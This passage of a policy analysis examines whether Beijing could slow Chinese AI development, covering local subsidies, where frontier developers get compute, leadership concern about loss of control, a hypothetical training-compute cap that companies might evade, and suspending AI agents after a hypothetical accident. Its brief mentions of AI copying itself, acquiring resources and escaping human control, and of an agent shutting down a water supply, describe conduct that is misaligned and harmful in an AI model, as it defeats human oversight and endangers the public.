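3. Beijing cannot reliably stop them.
4. So Beijing could not slow AI development.

The conclusion follows only with the added assumption that Beijing has no way to slow AI except through local officials. If local support accounted for a fifth of China's AI progress (an invented figure) and Beijing could not restrain that support at all, Beijing could still slow AI a great deal by acting on the other four fifths.

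The premises are also stronger for some kinds of slowing than for others.

| What Beijing wants less of | Do officials gain from it? | Does local support increase it? | Would Beijing struggle to stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasteful building | Yes | Yes, but it yields little usable AI | Partly |
| Spending on AI | Yes, while AI is a national priority | Yes | Partly, since AI spending is hard to separate out |
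| Use of AI products | Yes | Yes | Yes for software on users' own machines, less for online services |
| Frontier training | Mainly in a few cities | Somewhat, mostly for young companies | Probably not at first |

### Waste and money

Even if Beijing could not stop any of the surplus computing centres, it could still slow AI development, because those centres contribute so little to it. A sceptic might answer that even a badly planned centre helps China's chip industry. When a county buys Huawei chips that nobody rents, Huawei still gets paid and can spend the money on its next design.

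Good Chinese AI chips are scarce and chipmakers are not short of customers, so a chip that a county does not buy will probably go to a company that uses it. Cancelling a county's order might even speed up AI development.

Whether Beijing could redirect local spending is harder to judge. Cities have followed Beijing's choice of industries more closely since 2013, so many would probably drop AI from their plans if Beijing did. But AI Plus calls for almost every field to adopt AI, so a city told to cut its AI budget could keep much of the spending under health care or manufacturing. Auditors would find it easier to spot an order for 1,000 AI chips than a hospital contract that includes some AI software.

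Money that leaves one part of AI may also go to another, as when Beijing's instructions against Nvidia chips helped move orders to Huawei.

### The use of AI products

The sceptical argument is stronger for the use of AI. National targets for smart devices and agents give mayors a reason to subsidise them, and local governments are customers themselves. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, examines recruitment by six Chinese AI companies. It reports that some of Zhipu's advertisements named government institutions and state-owned companies as target clients.

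The best reason to think Beijing could slow AI is that most people use it over the internet, through a few big companies, and the CAC can take a registered service offline. But that would not stop models that companies have installed on their own servers. Zhipu earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue from running models on its customers' own infrastructure, Wu and colleagues report. Officials would have to visit each company or rely on its word that it had stopped using the model, and the nearest officials work for local governments that wanted the company to adopt AI.

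### Where frontier developers get their compute

The main objection to the sceptical argument is very strong for frontier training. A few companies train China's leading models, and they get most of their compute from their own clouds, big cloud suppliers or data centres abroad. Beijing could order these companies to slow down without having to discipline hundreds of cities.

| Developer | Compute in China | Compute abroad |
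|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Its own data centres and cloud | Trains models in Southeast Asia |
| ByteDance | Its own data centres and cloud | Trains models in Southeast Asia; large deployment in Malaysia |
| DeepSeek | Nvidia chips bought before American bans; building its own site in Inner Mongolia | Reported in 2025 to train at home instead |
| Moonshot | Rents from cloud companies; plans its own centres too | Probably some, but the amount is unclear |

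The overseas training became widely known in November 2025. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were using Nvidia's H20 chips in Southeast Asia after the United States banned their export to China. TechSpot explains that American rules allowed this at the time because a foreign company could buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers as a cloud service. Washington tightened those rules a year later, so the companies may now train more of their models in China.

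Companies' chip budgets are far larger than anything a city offers. ByteDance planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if it was allowed to buy them, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*. That is around a hundred times the voucher package Shanghai announced in 2025.

DeepSeek was the exception in late 2025, having stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans and trained its models in China, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia*. Moonshot was recruiting people to buy cloud computing and combine it with its own data centres. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with advanced Nvidia GB300 chips. 赛格大道 treats the use of overseas compute as an open secret in the industry.

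When a Chinese company trains its models abroad, Chinese inspectors can't see the machines, but the company stays in China. Its engineers write the code there while the chips run in Malaysia. Wu and colleagues found that 93% of the job advertisements that gave a location listed Beijing municipality, Shanghai or Hangzhou. Frontier AI is therefore concentrated in cities where the central leadership has the final say on top posts, while the surplus computing centres are often in counties where it does not.

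Local governments still play some part in frontier AI. Zhipu has local shareholders, and a fund platform under the state-owned Shanghai International Group backed the model developer MiniMax in 2023. One in four Shanghai AI companies that raised money in 2025 got some from a single city-backed fund, according to the magazine report that Fudan University republished. Wu and colleagues suggest that provinces competing to have their own leading companies may be one reason China's AI companies are less concentrated in one place than America's.

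Inner Mongolia also matters because companies building large computing sites there need land and power on a scale that only a cooperative local government can arrange. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in the region, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). In August 2026 the energy company Envision opened a computing campus in Ulanqab with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026).

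But DeepSeek wants the Huawei chips for answering users and has no current plans to train models on them. Wu and colleagues think Chinese developers generally do the same, often using domestic chips for inference but rarely for the main training of large models. A cap on training might therefore do Inner Mongolia little harm at first.

### Who would oppose a halt

Sceptics' best reply is that local support matters even if it never paid for a frontier model, because it brings AI into offices and factories and creates jobs and debts that depend on further growth. New users, employees and lenders then have a reason to oppose a halt.

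Shanghai has much to lose from a halt in AI development. Its 394 larger AI companies produced 637 billion yuan of output in 2025, 39.5% more than the year before. In poorer places, debt would be the concern. If a halt drove away a computing centre's few customers, the city might have to rescue its financing vehicle, and the province or the central government might have to help the city.

This reply is persuasive against a ban on using AI, which would hurt thousands of businesses within days, but less so against a limit on frontier training. Shanghai's software companies could keep selling products built on existing models, and a half-empty data centre that runs those models would keep its tenants. The losses would come only after the limit had been in place for some time, as Chinese products fell behind foreign ones.

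Opposition from local governments would not necessarily stop Beijing from slowing AI development. They depended on property far more than they depend on AI, yet they could not prevent Beijing from limiting developers' borrowing in 2020. They might still win exceptions, as they did for coal plants.

### What the leadership wants

Beijing may have the power to limit frontier training but no wish to use it. In April 2025, at the Politburo's second study session on AI (the first was in 2018), Xi called for China to "win superiority" in AI and redouble its efforts where it lagged. He also called for faster work on laws and ethical rules to keep AI safe and controllable. Of the six paragraphs on his speech in Xinhua's summary, one is mainly about risk.

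In the speech, Xi did not say how to choose between rapid development and control if the two seriously conflicted. He seems to have thought that rapid development requires control.

Official concern about losing control of AI has grown since then. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes two safety frameworks issued under the CAC's guidance. The 2024 framework said future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control. The 2025 framework added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026 Xi said AI should "always remain under human control".

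In November the Party journal *Seeking Truth* warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for slowing AI development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

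Other officials worry more about what people might do with AI. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that AI could pose an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. These fears are a good reason to supervise chatbots and agents closely, but not necessarily to stop training models. Chen also warned that American models could endanger China's infrastructure, which is a reason to build stronger Chinese models to defend it.

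Rivalry with the United States gives Beijing another reason not to slow down. Amodei's plan asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and to crack down on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Under the plan, China would have slowed down while losing much of the compute it needed to catch up again. China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering".

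The need for growth also makes it harder for Beijing to slow AI development, because AI investment helps local governments meet the centre's targets. Beijing did accept some delay when it kept out Nvidia chips to promote self-reliance. Limiting training for safety would mean accepting delay for a different reason, and the benefits would be harder to see.

### Expert views

Several experts doubt that Beijing would slow down at America's request. Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong told Fortune that Amodei's letter was a self-serving attempt to keep a shrinking lead. Chinese experts quoted by the state-run Global Times believe that both the American calls to slow down and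 the American refusals are meant to contain China, according to Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026).

George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the balance of technological power. He added that China needs no American permission "to accelerate or decelerate its AI investments". He assumes that Beijing could slow down if it chose to. Experts who expect no slowdown may therefore not dispute that Beijing could impose one.

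*Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that two senior Chinese researchers argued against a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen of Peng Cheng Laboratory, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not ended innovation.

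Gao is more open to restraint than his slogan suggests. He would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Some developers are working toward such systems. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Gao's exception could therefore one day cover some of the industry's most advanced work.

Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, said a difficulty with this approach is that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. If he is right, a rule that applies only once a model has become dangerous may take effect too late, and regulators would need to act on warning signs such as the size of a training run.

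Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA is somewhat more hopeful about cooperation. He told Fortune that Xi wants a "serious dialogue" on the safety of frontier models and that Chinese safety researchers worry about loss of control. But he thinks an agreement is "a long way" off, since the two countries have not settled which models to test or how. After meeting Xi in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed to "some joint guardrails". The countries had also announced a system for notifying each other of AI incidents, but Kanchwala reports that its status is unclear.

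None of these experts predicts that China will limit frontier training soon. The hopeful ones expect talks, testing and perhaps shared rules on particular dangers.

### Cities that pay for safety work

Some local support pays for research on AI's dangers rather than speeding AI up, which the sceptical argument leaves out. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the city backs, helped write a framework in 2025 that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Under the framework, a developer should suspend work on a model in the red zone or stop offering it. The framework is voluntary, but few documents from Chinese institutions come closer to describing when training should stop.

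Beijing municipality has supported similar work. It helped set up the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which builds models and has also brought Chinese and foreign scientists together to discuss extreme risks. The newer Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance focuses on safety.

The same city money often pays for both faster AI development and safety work. Shanghai AI Laboratory also runs a programme to speed up scientific discovery and a platform that makes different kinds of computing hardware easier to use. Shanghai's cyberspace officials have given more than 100 companies individual advice on complying with AI rules, according to the magazine report republished by Fudan University. Good advice can make a product safer and also get it to customers sooner. The head of the company that runs the city's model incubator said its guidance sessions help firms speed up development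 within the rules.

An order to end all local support for AI would therefore cut funding for some of the people who could tell Beijing which models are dangerous. An order ending only compute vouchers and support for construction would avoid this.

### A cap on large training runs

Suppose the State Council banned any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, a figure chosen only for illustration. A larger cluster would reach the cap sooner. The table's figures are for H100-class chips running at an assumed 40% of their rated speed.

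| H100-class chips | Time needed to reach the cap |
|---|---|
| 32,000 | 90 days |
| 10,000 | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years |
| 750 | 10.6 years |

The cap would only force companies with very large clusters to change their plans, and officials could watch all 52 facilities that had 10,000 or more AI chips in mid-2026. A typical district computing centre could ignore the cap, since its chips would be obsolete long before they reached it. Training abroad would not be an easy way around the cap, because anything above about 750 H100s now needs an American licence, a rule that would in effect help Beijing enforce its cap.

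Developers could still cheat. A developer could split one run into several and call each a separate model. It could also start from an already trained model that anyone can download, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, and add a run just below the cap. At DeepSeek's planned inference site, even job records that showed only inference would not prove that the site was only serving customers. Developers improve models partly by letting them practise tasks and rewarding good results, and much of that practice is inference.

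Employees would know about a violation, and the cloud company that owns the chips might notice it, because it sees which jobs its customers run. For openly released models, outsiders could estimate the training compute from the model's size and the amount of training data, if the developer disclosed that amount. Local officials would be less useful monitors, since few would have the expertise and some would want to keep a local champion.

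The cap would probably work well for several months, because the few executives who would have to obey it depend on Beijing's goodwill. After that it would weaken unless officials kept lowering it. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, then after three years a training run at the cap would produce a model that had once required eight times as much compute.

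American progress would put more pressure on the cap. Cottier estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's AI data centre near Hohhot has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. A cap low enough to slow Chinese companies would widen the gap, while one that barely constrained American companies might not affect Chinese ones at all. If China acted alone, it might grant favoured companies exceptions to a training cap, as it did with its limits on H200 imports. The cap would be more likely to last for years if the United States accepted the same limit and each country could check the other's compliance.

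### An order to suspend AI agents

If an AI agent caused a serious accident, perhaps by shutting down part of a city's water supply, Beijing would have a much stronger reason to halt all agents in the country than to cap AI training. George Chen says most Chinese people see AI safety as the government's job, so many would expect a quick response.

China has already done something similar with driverless taxis. On the evening of 31 March 2026, 80 to 100 of Baidu's robotaxis lost contact with the company's cloud computers and stopped on main roads in Wuhan. The stranded cars caused several rear-end collisions, and some passengers waited almost two hours on an elevated road, according to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). Baidu suspended the service across the city the next day.

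China also suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) reports that the driving-software company Momenta had a test licence in Shenzhen by late July. Baidu's cars returned to some of Wuhan's outer districts in August, according to *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (金融科技日报, 2026). By then, officials had completed a draft national standard that would require a car to handle a lost connection safely on its own.

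The freeze lasted long enough to matter, even though cities such as Wuhan had promoted robotaxis. But robotaxis are unusually easy to stop because they need permits, belong to a few companies and are visible on the road.

Big companies would run some agents online, and users would run others on their own machines. The big companies could probably switch theirs off within hours or days. Guidelines that the CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026 already require developers to improve their ability to intervene in an agent's behaviour and block it, according to The Straits Times. Copies of free agents such as OpenClaw, running on downloaded models, have no central off switch. Factories, hospitals and government offices would have to turn off their own agents.

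Local officials would have to do much of the checking, including in their own departments. Those who relied on agents to handle residents' applications might be reluctant to check closely. Companies could also dispute what counts as an agent. Under the May guidelines, users should keep the final decision over what an agent does, so a supplier might add a confirmation button and insist that its product was now only an assistant. Model suppliers would notice heavy automated use of their online services, but outsiders could not easily detect an agent on a factory's private network.

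Stopping everything at once could also cause accidents. The Wuhan cars were following a safety procedure when they stopped in traffic. Suddenly shutting down an agent that manages a warehouse or schedules hospital staff might do similar harm, so Beijing would probably have to exempt some users from the first day.

A complete suspension might hold for a few weeks at most. Judging by the robotaxi freeze, a narrower suspension of new products and the type of agent involved in the accident could last several months while officials wrote a safety standard. One-person companies would be among the first to ask for relief, and the districts that had recruited them would have good reason to support them.
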